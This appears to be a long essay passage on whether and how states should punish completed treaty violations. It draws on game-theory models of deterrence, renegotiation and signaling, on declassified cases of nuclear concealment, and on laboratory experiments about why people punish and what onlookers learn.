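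States can also write the penalty into the agreement. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly decides that the failure was beyond the member's control. The European Union's treaties come closer to fining a state for a breach that has already ended. If a member state ignores a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the Court can order periodic payments until the state complies, a lump sum, or both. In 2008 it ordered France to pay a lump sum of €10 million over a late law on genetically modified organisms. France had complied by the time the judges ruled, so periodic payments would have had no purpose, but the Court justified the lump sum partly as a way to prevent similar breaches.

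## Models of how punishing one breach protects an agreement

States deal with each other for decades, and other governments watch. A threat that failed to stop one breach may therefore still be worth carrying out, because doing so affects what the violator and the onlookers expect later. If two states dealt with each other only once, in private, a penalty after the fact would usually just leave both worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when a penalty is worth imposing.

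Punishing a breach deters onlookers only if they are unsure how the sender will respond to later breaches. If they already know, they learn nothing from the sanction. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store with branches in twenty towns, where a local competitor might open in one town after another. The store can start a price war against each newcomer, but price wars hurt the store too. In the last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it would not fight. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the twentieth competitor. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never fights. Economists showed in 1982 that this argument fails if the competitors are even slightly unsure whether the store is the kind that fights regardless of cost. A store that dislikes price wars will then fight early ones to keep later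 competitors unsure.

### Repeated games

Suppose two states have agreed not to build a certain weapon. In any year, each gets a benefit of 3 if both comply and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other state does, building brings a larger benefit that year (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both build and each gets 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When states with no authority above them play it only once, "decentralization is fatal to the collective good" (Barrett 1999), and cooperation needs some form of enforcement.

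Repetition can give each state a reason to comply. Suppose each state complies until the other builds, and then builds every year. States value later benefits less than present ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit next year counts for 90 percent of the same benefit now, a benefit in two years for 81 percent, and so on. Complying forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. Building is worth 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 14 in all after discounting. With these payoffs, the threat of losing future cooperation keeps both states in the agreement as long as the discount factor is at least 0.5.

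Neither state in this game ever breaks the agreement, so neither has to carry out its threat. Real breaches happen because a government doubts the threat, or because it gains more from the breach than the others realized. A completed violation also differs from a year of cheating in the game because the violator gets its gain at once and keeps it, and the other parties may want to go on observing the ban among themselves. The penalty is therefore simpler to treat as something separate from the ban, such as lost trade.

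### When a breach pays

A breach pays if the violator's gain is larger than the penalty it can expect:

gain > (chance of detection and punishment) × (discounted penalty)

Suppose the gain from the breach is 100 and the senders respond with sanctions that cost the violator 20 a year for ten years, starting at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the yearly losses count for 20, 18, 16.2 and so on, down to 7.7 in the tenth year, and add up to about 130. If the violator sees an 80 percent chance of suffering them, the expected penalty is about 104, which is more than the gain. At a 60 percent chance, the expected penalty falls to about 78, and the violator still comes out ahead by breaching. The violator breaks even at a chance of roughly 77 percent.

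The chance that a breach is punished depends on whether the senders detect it and whether they then impose the penalty. If they detect 80 percent of breaches and punish three quarters of those, they punish 60 percent of all breaches. Better inspections raise this share only if the senders act on what the inspectors find.

Timing and duration matter as well:

| Sanctions of 20 a year | Value if certain | At an 80% chance | At a 60% chance |
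|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years, starting at once | 130 | 104 | 78 |
| Ten years, starting a year late | 117 | 94 | 70 |
| Six years, starting at once | 94 | 75 | 56 |
| Permanent, starting at once | 200 | 160 | 120 |

If the chance of punishment is 80 percent, a one-year delay is enough to make the breach profitable. Impatience can have the same effect. If the violator's leaders discount the future by a factor of 0.8 a year, perhaps because they expect to lose office soon, ten years of sanctions amount to a loss of only 89 for them, and even certain punishment would not stop them.

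The violator's gain is probably the weakest part of this calculation. A government that believes a weapon will save it from invasion may value the weapon above any loss of trade, in which case no penalty in the table would deter it. The breach may also reduce the penalty by making the violator strong enough to scare off its punishers.

### When punishing pays

By the time the senders decide, the violator has its 100, so that part of the calculation is over. What they can still affect is the chance of further breaches, by the same state or by others. Punishing pays if its cost is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

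cost < (number of possible later breaches) × (fall in the probability of each) × (harm of each)

The fall in probability is how much less likely a later breach is if the senders punish this one than if they let it pass. Suppose that five later breaches are possible, that punishing this one makes each of them 4 percentage points less likely, and that each would do the senders 200 of harm. The expected benefit is 5 × 0.04 × 200 = 40. If the sanctions themselves do the senders 30 of harm, they are worth imposing. If the fall is only 2 points, the benefit is 20 and they are not. The senders break even at 3 points, a fall so small that they could easily misjudge whether punishing would achieve it.

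The violator's condition suggests where such a fall would come from. Suppose that onlookers expect punishment with 60 percent probability if the senders do nothing now, and with 80 percent probability if they act. The expected penalty for a later breach then rises from 78 to 104. Punishing changes the decision only of governments whose gain from a breach lies between those two figures, because those with less to gain would have complied anyway and those with more to gain will still breach. If there is a 4 percent chance that a given government's gain falls in that range, the probability that it breaches falls by 4 percentage points. A sender that wants to justify a penalty by deterrence should therefore be able to name some states that are close to breaking the rule but not determined to.

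The formula also slightly overstates the benefit of punishment, because it ignores when the later breaches would happen. If the five opportunities come one a year, starting next year, and the senders use an annual discount factor of 0.9, the benefit drops from 40 to about 29.5, just below the cost of 30. That cost includes only the senders' own losses, not the harm to people in the target state who had no part in the violation.

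### Leaving the punishment to others

So far the senders have acted as one. Now suppose they are four states, each of which gets 10 of the total benefit of 40 from deterrence. None would pay 30 to impose the sanctions alone. If they share the cost equally, each pays 7.5 and gets 10, so all four are better off than if nobody punishes.

Each of them would do better still by dropping out. Suppose the sanctions lose a quarter of their effect when one of the four states withdraws. That state saves 7.5 and loses only 2.5, a quarter of its own benefit, while the other three bear most of the loss. The same is true for each of the others, so all four may leave the sanctions to someone else even though they all want them imposed.

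Second-order free riders keep a rule but leave its enforcement to others, whereas first-order free riders break a rule that others keep. Rhodesia's neighbors and trading partners were second-order free riders when they traded heavily with it, regardless of their opinion of Smith.

An unequal group can sometimes avoid the problem. If one state gets 35 of the 40, it will accept a loss of 30 even if nobody helps. The rule then depends on that state's continued interest in it, and the state has little reason to punish breaches that hurt only the others.

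### Punishing those who do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied second-order free riding with two computer models. In his norms game, each of twenty players in turn gets an opportunity to defect. A player who defects gains 3, and every other player loses 1. Each of the others has some chance of seeing the defection, and anyone who sees it can punish the defector. A punishment takes 9 from the defector and 2 from the punisher.

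Each player has a level of boldness, which determines how large a risk of being seen it will accept when defecting, and a level of vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After every four rounds, the computer copies the players with the highest scores, removes those with the lowest and makes a few random changes, so strategies that do well spread without the players calculating anything.

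Axelrod ran the game five times, for 100 generations each, and got three different outcomes. He concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. Punishing lowers a vengeful player's own score but benefits everyone, so vengeful players fall behind players who punish nobody. As vengefulness dies out, boldness becomes an advantage.

His second model added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing norms. A player who sees a defection and doesn't punish it can also be punished. As in the first model, the punished player loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. In all five runs, the players became vengeful, boldness dropped and the norm held. Axelrod concluded that metanorms could prevent defections if the starting conditions were favorable enough.

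States sometimes punish other states for not punishing a violator, but doing so can strain relations with allies. After the crackdown on the Solidarity movement in Poland, the United States asked its allies to stop supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline. They refused, and in 1982 Washington imposed sanctions on foreign companies that kept supplying them. The allies protested, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions within months.

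Not all of Axelrod's computer results held up in longer runs. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both models and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which no computer available to Axelrod could have done. In the norms game the norm nearly always collapsed, as he had said. In the metanorms game the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

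When the norm works well, players defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. Anyone who sees a defection is then probably the only witness, so nobody will notice if he doesn't punish it. Forgiving players avoid the losses that come from punishing and escape punishment themselves, so they slowly replace the vengeful ones. Eventually so few players are willing to punish that players can gain by defecting again.

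Galan and Izquierdo also changed some of Axelrod's assumptions. A player could gain at most 3 a round by defecting, but could in principle lose 171 to punishment for it, and as much as 3,078 for failing to punish others. The norm collapsed quickly when they cut both what players lost by punishing a non-punisher and what the non-punisher lost to a tenth, which they thought more realistic. It also collapsed faster with fewer random changes, or with some other ways of choosing which players to copy. Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost every run, because players then defected often enough for others to catch and punish non-punishers.

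I would not read either result as a forecast about governments, which reason about the future and differ greatly in power. But the explanation for the collapse is a concern for any agreement against rare, serious violations. Years may pass without a breach, leaving the parties with no evidence about whether the others would enforce the rule. They could get some evidence by consistently imposing small penalties for small failures, such as late reports or obstructed inspections.

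The stable version also relies on an assumption that may not hold for states. Axelrod's players were as likely to punish a non-punisher as a defector, because a single parameter set both probabilities. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last without this link between the two kinds of punishment. A government might well sanction a violator without ever considering sanctions against an ally that declined to join in.

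### The temptation to forgive

In the two-state game, the punishment for building is that both states build forever. This gives each state 1 a year, worth 10 in total, whereas returning to mutual compliance would give each a total of 30. After a breach, both would therefore gain by agreeing to overlook it and comply again. If a potential violator expects this, the threat does not deter it.

Players might not carry out punishments that leave everyone worse off, a problem economists call renegotiation. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed that in many games this problem strictly limits how much cooperation threats can sustain. An agreement is "renegotiation-proof" only if, roughly, the parties never reach a point where they would all rather switch to another credible arrangement. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* addresses the same problem.

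The usual solution is a punishment that benefits the punisher. Suppose that, after a breach, the violator has to comply for one year while the other state builds, and that both then return to compliance. The punisher gets 5 that year and 3 a year afterwards, worth 32 in all. It would get only 30 by forgiving at once, so it has no reason to renegotiate. The violator gets nothing that year and 27 from the later ones. If it refuses the punishment, it gets 1 this year and faces the same demand next year, which is worth 25.3 in all, so it is better off accepting. Breaking the agreement in the first place is worth 5 plus 24.3, or 29.3, slightly less than the 30 from complying, so one year of punishment is enough to deter a breach.

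This does not help much with a target that will not comply however harshly it is punished, since penance needs its cooperation. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) faces the same difficulty with business cartels. A price war against a firm that breaks the agreement hurts every member, so the others are tempted to ignore the violation, whereas a fine paid to them gives them a reason to insist on punishment. But the firm will pay the fine only if the others can threaten it with a harsher punishment that does not depend on its consent.

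This is an argument for states to choose sanctions that cost the senders little or even benefit them, and that require nothing from the target. For example, a tariff on the violator's exports brings in revenue, and the other members of a joint project can divide up the violator's share of the contracts. Senders will be less tempted to drop such measures early. However, onlookers may suspect that they are punishing for profit, and anyone who profits from a sanction may want to keep it long after it has served its purpose.

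In the earlier example, expecting sanctions to end just one year early can make a breach worthwhile. At an 80 percent chance of punishment, ten years of sanctions meant an expected loss to the violator of 104, just enough to outweigh a gain of 100. If the violator expects the senders to lift sanctions after nine years, the expected loss drops to 98, which is less than the gain. The senders can easily promise ten years, but they will decide again every year whether to continue, and by the eighth or ninth they may have new leaders who want to resume trade.

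When there are several senders, the violator can win them back one at a time by offering each good terms to resume normal trade. The economists Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that medieval merchant guilds existed partly to prevent this. A ruler who had mistreated foreign merchants could break their boycott by offering a few of them special terms, unless the guild could stop its members from accepting.

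Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, modeled treaties with many parties, assuming that states look after their collective interests as well as their individual ones. He proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. What counts as small depends on the problem, since three countries can be too many for some problems and 200 can still be a small number for others. The size of a coalition is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of whether its threats are credible.

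*Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* lists two counterintuitive predictions of these models: cooperation increases as contributions get more expensive, and the number of cooperators does not depend on the size of the group. The first prediction makes sense if states punish by withholding their own contributions, because they save more by punishing when contributions are expensive and so are less tempted to forgive. This reasoning does not apply to trade sanctions, where the punishers usually give something up.

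### What a costly sanction reveals

Onlookers have to guess how much the senders care about the rule, and senders have a reason to exaggerate. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make themselves believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that their own citizens will hold against them if they back down. Tying their hands hurts leaders only if they break their word. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts that Schelling had proposed this method in the 1950s as a way for the United States to make its threats to defend distant interests believable.

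Suppose onlookers cannot tell whether a sender is committed to a rule or mostly indifferent to it. A committed sender would gain 40 if onlookers believed it was committed, because they would then be less likely to break a rule it cares about. An indifferent sender would gain only 20 from the same belief. If the sanction costs the sender 5, both kinds would impose it, and onlookers would learn nothing. If it costs 30, only a committed sender would impose it, so doing so proves commitment. If it costs 50, neither would impose it. A sanction is therefore informative only if it costs more than an indifferent sender would gain by appearing committed. Whether a sanction costs enough depends on the sender, because a loss that would hurt New Zealand might go unnoticed in the United States.

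This still does not explain why the target should suffer. Part of the answer is that an onlooker considering a violation wants to know whether it would be punished. A sender that burns its own money shows that it cares, but not that it would cut off a trading partner. Actually cutting one off is much better evidence that it would do the same to the onlooker.

Signaling and deterrence are also somewhat in tension here. Onlookers learn little about the sender's commitment from a sanction that costs the target 20 a year and the sender almost nothing. But it may deter them very well, since they have no reason to doubt that the sender would use it again. Sanctions that are expensive for the sender are most useful as signals when the penalty onlookers ought to fear is also expensive to impose and they doubt the sender would pay for it.

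Most trade sanctions do not fit neatly into either of Fearon's categories, because the sender loses its exports year by year. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls such future losses installment costs. His example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and yearly maintenance is an installment cost. He adds a fourth category, reducible costs, which the sender incurs now but can offset later by doing what it threatened to do. In his experiments, sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high.

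The sender can stop installments early, a weakness that sunk costs lack. If a government announces ten years of sanctions, onlookers on the first day have to discount the nine years that follow the first. Quek notes that such a sender may need to tie its hands as well. It could, for example, pass a law that continues the sanctions unless the legislature votes to end them.

A leader can also help protect an agreement before any breach by tying his hands, which here means publicly promising to punish any violation. The promise gives him a reason to impose sanctions even when the violation is complete and they will achieve nothing with the target. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war. Sanctions seem likely to involve the same trade-off, because a government that has promised to punish every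 breach will have to punish some that it would be wiser to overlook.

The leaders in Fearon's model also never bluff. They do not create or incur costs and then fail to respond when someone challenges them. Fearon found this puzzling, since actual governments sometimes do. Real signals also mix the two mechanisms. Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, and so does a sanction that a president announces on television and that loses exporters their customers. An onlooker may have trouble telling whether the president is showing resolve or avoiding embarrassment, although the difference may not matter much for deterrence.

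### When publicity weakens the rule

Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, dispute the assumption behind these models that it is good for more people to know about a punished breach. They argue that it often isn't, because publicizing the punishment also publicizes the breach. Governments that learn how common violations are may conclude that breaking the rule is less shameful than they thought (the pessimism mechanism), and those that learn of a dangerous violation nearby may copy it to defend themselves (the threat mechanism).

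The pessimism mechanism comes from sociology. In 1949 Wilbert Moore and Melvin Tumin wrote that a system of norms "may suffer more from knowledge of violations than from the violations themselves". Later research on behavior such as tax compliance found that people are more likely to obey a rule if they underestimate how many others break it. Among states, Carnegie and Carson expect the effect to be strongest for new rules and to disappear if everyone already assumes violations are common.

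The formal model has three states. A may break the rule. E, the enforcer, sees whether A did and can reveal the violation or hide it. B sees only what E reveals and then decides whether to break the rule itself. To illustrate with my own numbers, suppose B would lose 4 by breaking the rule if A has complied, and gain 4 if A has broken it, because B then needs to defend itself. If E stays silent, B will comply as long as it thinks A has probably complied. If E reveals a violation that A refuses to reverse, B knows that A has broken the rule and breaks it too.

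E's best policy is therefore to reveal a violation if exposure and punishment will make A reverse it, or if B would comply anyway. If A will not reverse the violation and revealing it would lead B to break the rule too, E should hide it. This counts against punishing completed violations, because A's refusal to reverse course is what gives E a reason to stay silent.

Carnegie and Carson tested this on American decisions about thirteen nuclear programs, using declassified documents. They found that the United States hid what it knew about the programs of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and pre-1990 Iraq. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek weapons or Soviet protection, and that countries as far away as Japan and Sweden might reconsider their own restraint. Henry Kissinger, President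 Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that year to keep the arsenal secret.

The United States did publicize South Korea's program in 1975, when it expected to be able to stop the program, and it succeeded. It also publicized Brazil's program. American officials did not think they could stop Brazil, but they saw little danger that other countries would follow.

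The documents are good evidence that officials worried about publicity, but weaker evidence that they were right, because nobody knows what Egypt or Sweden would have done after an announcement. Officials may instead have kept quiet to protect a friendly government, especially since American law could require sanctions once a program became public. Carnegie and Carson answer that India and Iraq were not American allies, though they concede that this explanation has some force for Pakistan. They also count private warnings to other governments and deliberate leaks as publicity, which makes the distinction between hiding and revealing a violation less clear.

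For simplicity, the model assumes that B's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, so in the algebra only the need for self-defense changes B's decision. Support for the pessimism mechanism comes from the verbal argument and the documents. A more important limit is that B never faces a penalty of its own, so the model leaves out the main benefit of punishing A in front of B, which is that B may expect the same treatment.

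Concealment also has a drawback. If B knows that E sometimes hides violations, E's silence is less reassuring, and B might arm itself against a violation that never happened. Carnegie and Carson suggest that international inspectors could help, because they are less free than a government to keep quiet.

The sender's condition can include the harm from publicity. Suppose, as before, that punishing a breach makes each of five later breaches 4 points less likely, but that the sanctions also reveal a secret violation, which makes each later breach 2 points more likely. The net reduction is 2 points and the benefit is 20, less than the cost of 30, so the senders should keep the violation secret if they can. If the violator has already announced a nuclear test, any damage from the news happens whether or not the senders respond, so the full 4 points count in favor of the penalty.

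## Experiments on why people punish and what onlookers learn

In Selten's chain-store game, the store gives up fighting in the last town because it has no later competitor to deter. Likewise, someone who cared only about money would never pay to punish a stranger they will not meet again, but many people in the laboratory do. Experimenters have used games and questionnaires to find out why, mostly with students and small sums of money.

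### Paying to punish free riders

Economists often study punishment with a public goods game. Four players each get 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it earns 1.6 for the group but only 0.4 for the person who gave it. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20, but any one of them would do even better by keeping their tokens while the others contribute. People usually contribute something at first, then less and less in later rounds.

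Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players see one another's contributions and then pay to reduce one another's earnings, and contributions rose markedly. In a stricter version from 2002, with 240 students in Zurich, nobody met the same person twice, and each token a player spent on punishment took three from the target. Even so, 84 percent of the players punished someone at least once in six rounds, and most of the punishment was by above-average contributors against below-average ones. Cooperation grew while players could punish but broke down without punishment.

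The punishers gained nothing from punishing, because when a free rider improved, only his later partners benefited. Fehr and Gächter thought the punishers acted out of anger. But the free riders got a new chance to comply in every round, and many took it. Sanctions against a state that has completed a violation and will not change course would not produce that improvement. They would leave only the cost, the anger, and whatever other states learned from watching.

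### Punishment by people who were not harmed

Governments often sanction violations that did them no direct harm. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher studied the equivalent among individuals in 2004. Their first experiment had 22 groups of three. One player had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first, who lost three points for each one spent. At each level of giving below half, about 60 percent of the third players punished. They spent an average of 14 points on punishing a player who gave nothing, which took away 42 of his points.

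This punishment was not quite enough to make selfishness unprofitable, since a player lost about 8.4 points to it for every 10 he held back. Players gave 24.5 points on average, not much more than the roughly 20 percent that people give in similar games where nobody can punish them. Third parties were willing to enforce a norm of sharing, but the prospect of their punishment seems to have had little effect on behavior.

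Fehr and Fischbacher also used a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players could each keep 10 points or hand them to the other, who would receive 30. When one player kept his points and the other handed his over, 46 percent of the third parties punished the one who kept them. When both kept their points, only 21 percent punished either of them, and the punishments were far lighter. A state that broke an agreement could claim that its rival was breaking it too, an excuse that most of these third parties accepted.

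In a separate comparison with 92 participants, victims punished harder than outsiders did. For every 10 points a selfish player held back, victims took away about 13.6 and outsiders about 6.2. Holding back points therefore left the player better off if only an outsider could punish, and worse off if the victim could. Carpenter and Matthews, in *Norm Enforcement*, note that the outsiders' punishment may have been too weak only because each game had a single third party. Several outsiders could have taken more between them, unless each left the punishing to the others (second-order free riding).

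The threat of punishment can also work because people overestimate it. In a prisoner's dilemma played by about 1,100 children aged 7 to 11, adding a third party who could punish raised cooperation, partly because the children expected far more punishment than they would have received. Such a belief would help an agreement, but it might not survive a few serious violations that everyone saw go unpunished.

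### Desert and deterrence in sentencing

People's willingness to pay to punish does not show why they punish. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) tried to find out by varying the details of a crime. If people punish to give offenders what they deserve, they should choose a heavier sentence when the crime is more serious or the offender's motive is worse. If they punish to deter, they should choose a heavier sentence when the crime is hard to detect, because a penalty that is rarely imposed must be larger to deter, and when the sentence will be widely publicized, because more potential offenders will hear of it.

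In the first study, 336 Princeton students read about an employee who embezzled money or dumped toxic waste, and recommended a punishment on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the less blameworthy versions of the crime an average of 4.1 and the more blameworthy ones 5.4. Making the crime harder to detect or the sentence more public had no measurable effect. A second study with 329 students used stronger versions of both changes and found the same pattern. The students correctly answered questions about detection and publicity, so they had noticed this information but did not use it.

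Ninety-six of the students in the second study then sentenced the same offender twice more, once to give him his just deserts and once to deter others. Their sentences barely changed when they focused on just deserts, going from 3.8 to 3.7. When they focused on deterrence, their sentences rose to 4.8, whether or not the crime was easy to detect.

The third study helps explain why surveys find so much support for deterrence. Before learning that the police had caught anyone, 351 students rated how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and how much into preventing similar crimes. They favored prevention, by 5.5 to 4.2. Once they had a particular offender to sentence, they again based his sentence on how bad his conduct was. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found that sentences did not depend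 on how likely the offender was to reoffend either. Carlsmith's *On Justifying Punishment* (2008) reported that people in nationally representative samples supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

If voters think about states in the same way, they will want a sanction that matches their outrage, and may call it deterrence. The calculations in the previous section depended on the chance of detection and on how many governments were close to breaking the rule, and these students ignored facts of that kind. A poll in which most people want sanctions "to deter others" is therefore weak evidence that they have judged whether sanctions will deter anyone. But the students in the 2002 studies paid nothing for the sentences they chose and knew that no real person would serve them. They might have considered consequences more if they had been spending their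 own money.

### Punishment the offender never learns about

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, let people spend their own money to punish an offender, but removed any chance of teaching the offender a lesson. The subjects were 111 men in Zurich, who each played 54 games with different partners. In each game, the subject and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the amount entrusted. The trustee then returned none, a quarter or half of one player's money, while a computer decided how much the other got back. Finally, the subject received 5 more francs and could spend them to take away twice as much from the trustee.

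In some games, the trustee would receive a letter telling him whether the subject had punished him. In others, he would never find out, and he could not work it out from his payment because he did not know how much money he had started with. The subjects had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

Even when the punishment was hidden, subjects were more likely to punish a trustee who kept everything than one who shared, and they spent more on it. In some games a computer chose the trustee's returns, to check whether subjects simply resented people with more money. Subjects spent less on hidden punishment in those games, so the trustee's choice mattered to them as well as the result. They also used hidden punishment on behalf of the bystander, though less than for themselves, and the evidence on how much they spent for him was borderline.

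Subjects punished unfair trustees more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out about the punishment. The subjects may have wanted to enforce the norm, but Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have wanted to make the trustee feel bad.

The subjects' own explanations were misleading. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated deterrence at 3.06 as a reason for punishing and retribution at only 1.75. Those who rated deterrence highly did spend more when the trustee would find out. But ratings of retribution were unrelated to how much subjects spent on hidden punishment, or to anything else they did. People may not know that they want retribution, or may not like to admit it. This supports Nossal's suspicion that leaders leave the motive out of their speeches and memoirs.

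These experiments closely resemble the case of a target that will not change its behavior, and they suggest that many people would still want to punish it. This could help deterrence, because a government whose public enjoys punishing looks more like a chain store that fights regardless of cost. A state considering a violation could not count on the senders to stop punishing it just because punishment had become pointless. But the men in Zurich spent at most 5 francs at a time, and the researchers paid out only one of the 54 games. Retribution may be much less popular when people would lose their jobs because of it.

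### Disapproval without a fine

Feinberg imagined a ritual that would condemn an offender without hurting him. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003) tested a much simpler version at Purdue University and in Lyon, in *Monetary and Non-Monetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*. Their groups played thirty rounds of the public goods game, with sanctions available only in the middle ten. In some groups, players could pay to fine one another. In others, they could only send each other between zero and ten points of disapproval, which were free to send and did not reduce the recipient's earnings.

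Disapproval raised contributions, at least at first. In the groups with fines, the average contribution rose from 6.0 tokens in the first ten rounds to 11.1 in the middle ten. In the groups with disapproval points, it rose from 6.6 to 9.0. Contributions did not differ significantly between the two kinds of groups for the first five rounds after sanctions became available, but by the twentieth round they were clearly higher in the groups with fines. When the sanctions ended, average contributions fell in all 23 groups.

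Words also cost players less than fines did. At first, fines destroyed more money than the extra cooperation produced, so average earnings fell. Earnings under the two systems became similar only in the last five rounds with sanctions, when contributions under fines had risen and players were fining one another less. Charles Noussair and Steven Tucker later let players use both kinds of sanction, and the combination raised contributions and earnings more than either did alone. This result gives some support to the traditional practice of combining condemnation with hard treatment.

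Disapproval seems to work only in a continuing relationship. When the computer put players in new groups every round, the average contribution with disapproval points was only 5.0 tokens. Masclet and colleagues suggest that in a lasting group, disapproval can serve as a warning that the sender will stop contributing too. A player may also dislike being disapproved of. Neither reason applies to a government that has already discounted the loss of cooperation and rejects the other states' right to judge it.

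Expressing disapproval may do more for the people who express it. Crockett and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who could tell someone what they thought of him had less need to take his money. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates a message to be as effective as a harmful one. This finding concerns people's expectations rather than offenders' behavior, and the results from Purdue and Lyon suggest that the expectation is too optimistic over ten rounds.

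Players in Masclet's experiment saw only the points they had received themselves. Because they never saw anyone else being condemned, the experiment does not show how condemning one government affects others.

### What onlookers infer about the act and the punisher

In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) studied onlookers by describing imaginary societies in which an authority decides whether and how to punish someone. They varied what participants believed beforehand about the act and the authority. They proposed that people who see a punishment simultaneously infer how wrong the act was and why the authority punished it. Their formal model starts from how authorities with different motives would choose a punishment, and works backward from the punishment to the motives.

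Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) developed this further in *What people learn from punishment*. According to MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants rated how wrong the act was, how much the authority cared about justice, how selfish it was, and how biased it was for or against the person it punished. They gave these ratings when they first read about the society and again after seeing what the authority did. The researchers conclude that one cannot understand the effects of punishment without considering together what people infer about the act and what they infer about the authority.

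Some invented numbers show what this could mean for sanctions. Suppose an onlooker thinks a forbidden act is equally likely to have been serious or minor, and the sender equally likely to be impartial or hostile to the target. An impartial sender would punish a serious act with 80 percent probability and a minor one with 20 percent, while a hostile sender would punish either with 80 percent probability. After seeing a sanction, the onlooker should raise both the probability that the act was serious and the probability that the sender is hostile from 50 to about 62 percent. The probability of a serious act would rise to 80 percent for an onlooker who had been sure the sender was impartial, but stay at 50 percent for one who had been sure the sender was hostile.

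Now suppose that the target is the sender's ally, and that a biased sender would punish an ally with only 10 percent probability, whatever the ally did. If the sender punishes it, the onlooker should think it 75 percent likely that the act was serious and 83 percent likely that the sender is impartial. The same sanction is stronger evidence about the rule when the sender has a reason not to impose it. The example quantifies the old complaint that onlookers learn less from selective condemnation.

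Senders can anticipate these judgments. The same three researchers, in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, modeled punishers who choose partly based on what observers will think of their motives. They might withhold a deserved penalty to avoid looking vindictive, or punish a friend to look fair. Governments could help make a sanction look fair by submitting the facts to an independent panel before announcing it.

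The participants in these studies had no connection to the societies they read about, and they only gave ratings. Someone can believe that others consider an act wrong and still do it. To test whether punishing one irreversible act prevents the next, experimenters would need a game in which one player does something he cannot undo, a second decides whether to punish him, and a third watches before choosing whether to do what the first player did.

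### When penalties backfire

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tracked late pick-ups at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six of the centers began charging parents 10 shekels, less than three dollars, each time they came more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, late pick-ups at those centers about doubled. When the centers dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents went on coming late just as often.

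The usual explanation is that parents came to treat the fine as a price. They had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now they were buying extra child care at a good rate. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered that the fine might have taught parents something about the centers. Before the fine, a parent might have worried that repeated lateness would have some unpleasant consequence. Afterwards he knew that the worst the center would do was charge him 10 shekels. This second explanation fits well with the idea that people use a penalty to learn about whoever imposes it.

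A treaty that sets a modest fine for a serious breach could fail in two ways. A government might consider the matter closed once it had paid, and others might conclude that the parties did not care much about the breach. Stating plainly that payment does not make the breach acceptable might help with the first problem, and a large penalty would help with the second. The comparison with late parents is limited, though, because parents can be late every day for small reasons, while few governments will ever be able to commit this kind of violation, and those that can will probably not decide on the basis of guilt.

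Formal incentives can also weaken informal enforcement. Fuster and Meier ran a public goods game in which players could punish one another, and added private rewards for contributors. With the rewards, players punished free riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without them.

Some people punish those who cooperate. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In Boston and Copenhagen, players punished mainly those who gave less than they did, and cooperation grew. Players in Athens and Muscat also heavily punished those who gave as much as they did or more, and being able to punish did little to increase cooperation. This antisocial punishment was more common where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker.

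Revenge could explain some of the punishment of cooperators, since low contributors had often been punished before and could guess who was responsible. Spite is another possibility. In the experiment at Purdue and in Lyon, low contributors were more inclined to punish high contributors, but this pattern mostly disappeared when punishment points took no money away. The men in Zurich occasionally punished fair trustees too, and spent no more on it when the trustee would find out. In both experiments, people who punished cooperators seem to have wanted to do damage more than to send a message.

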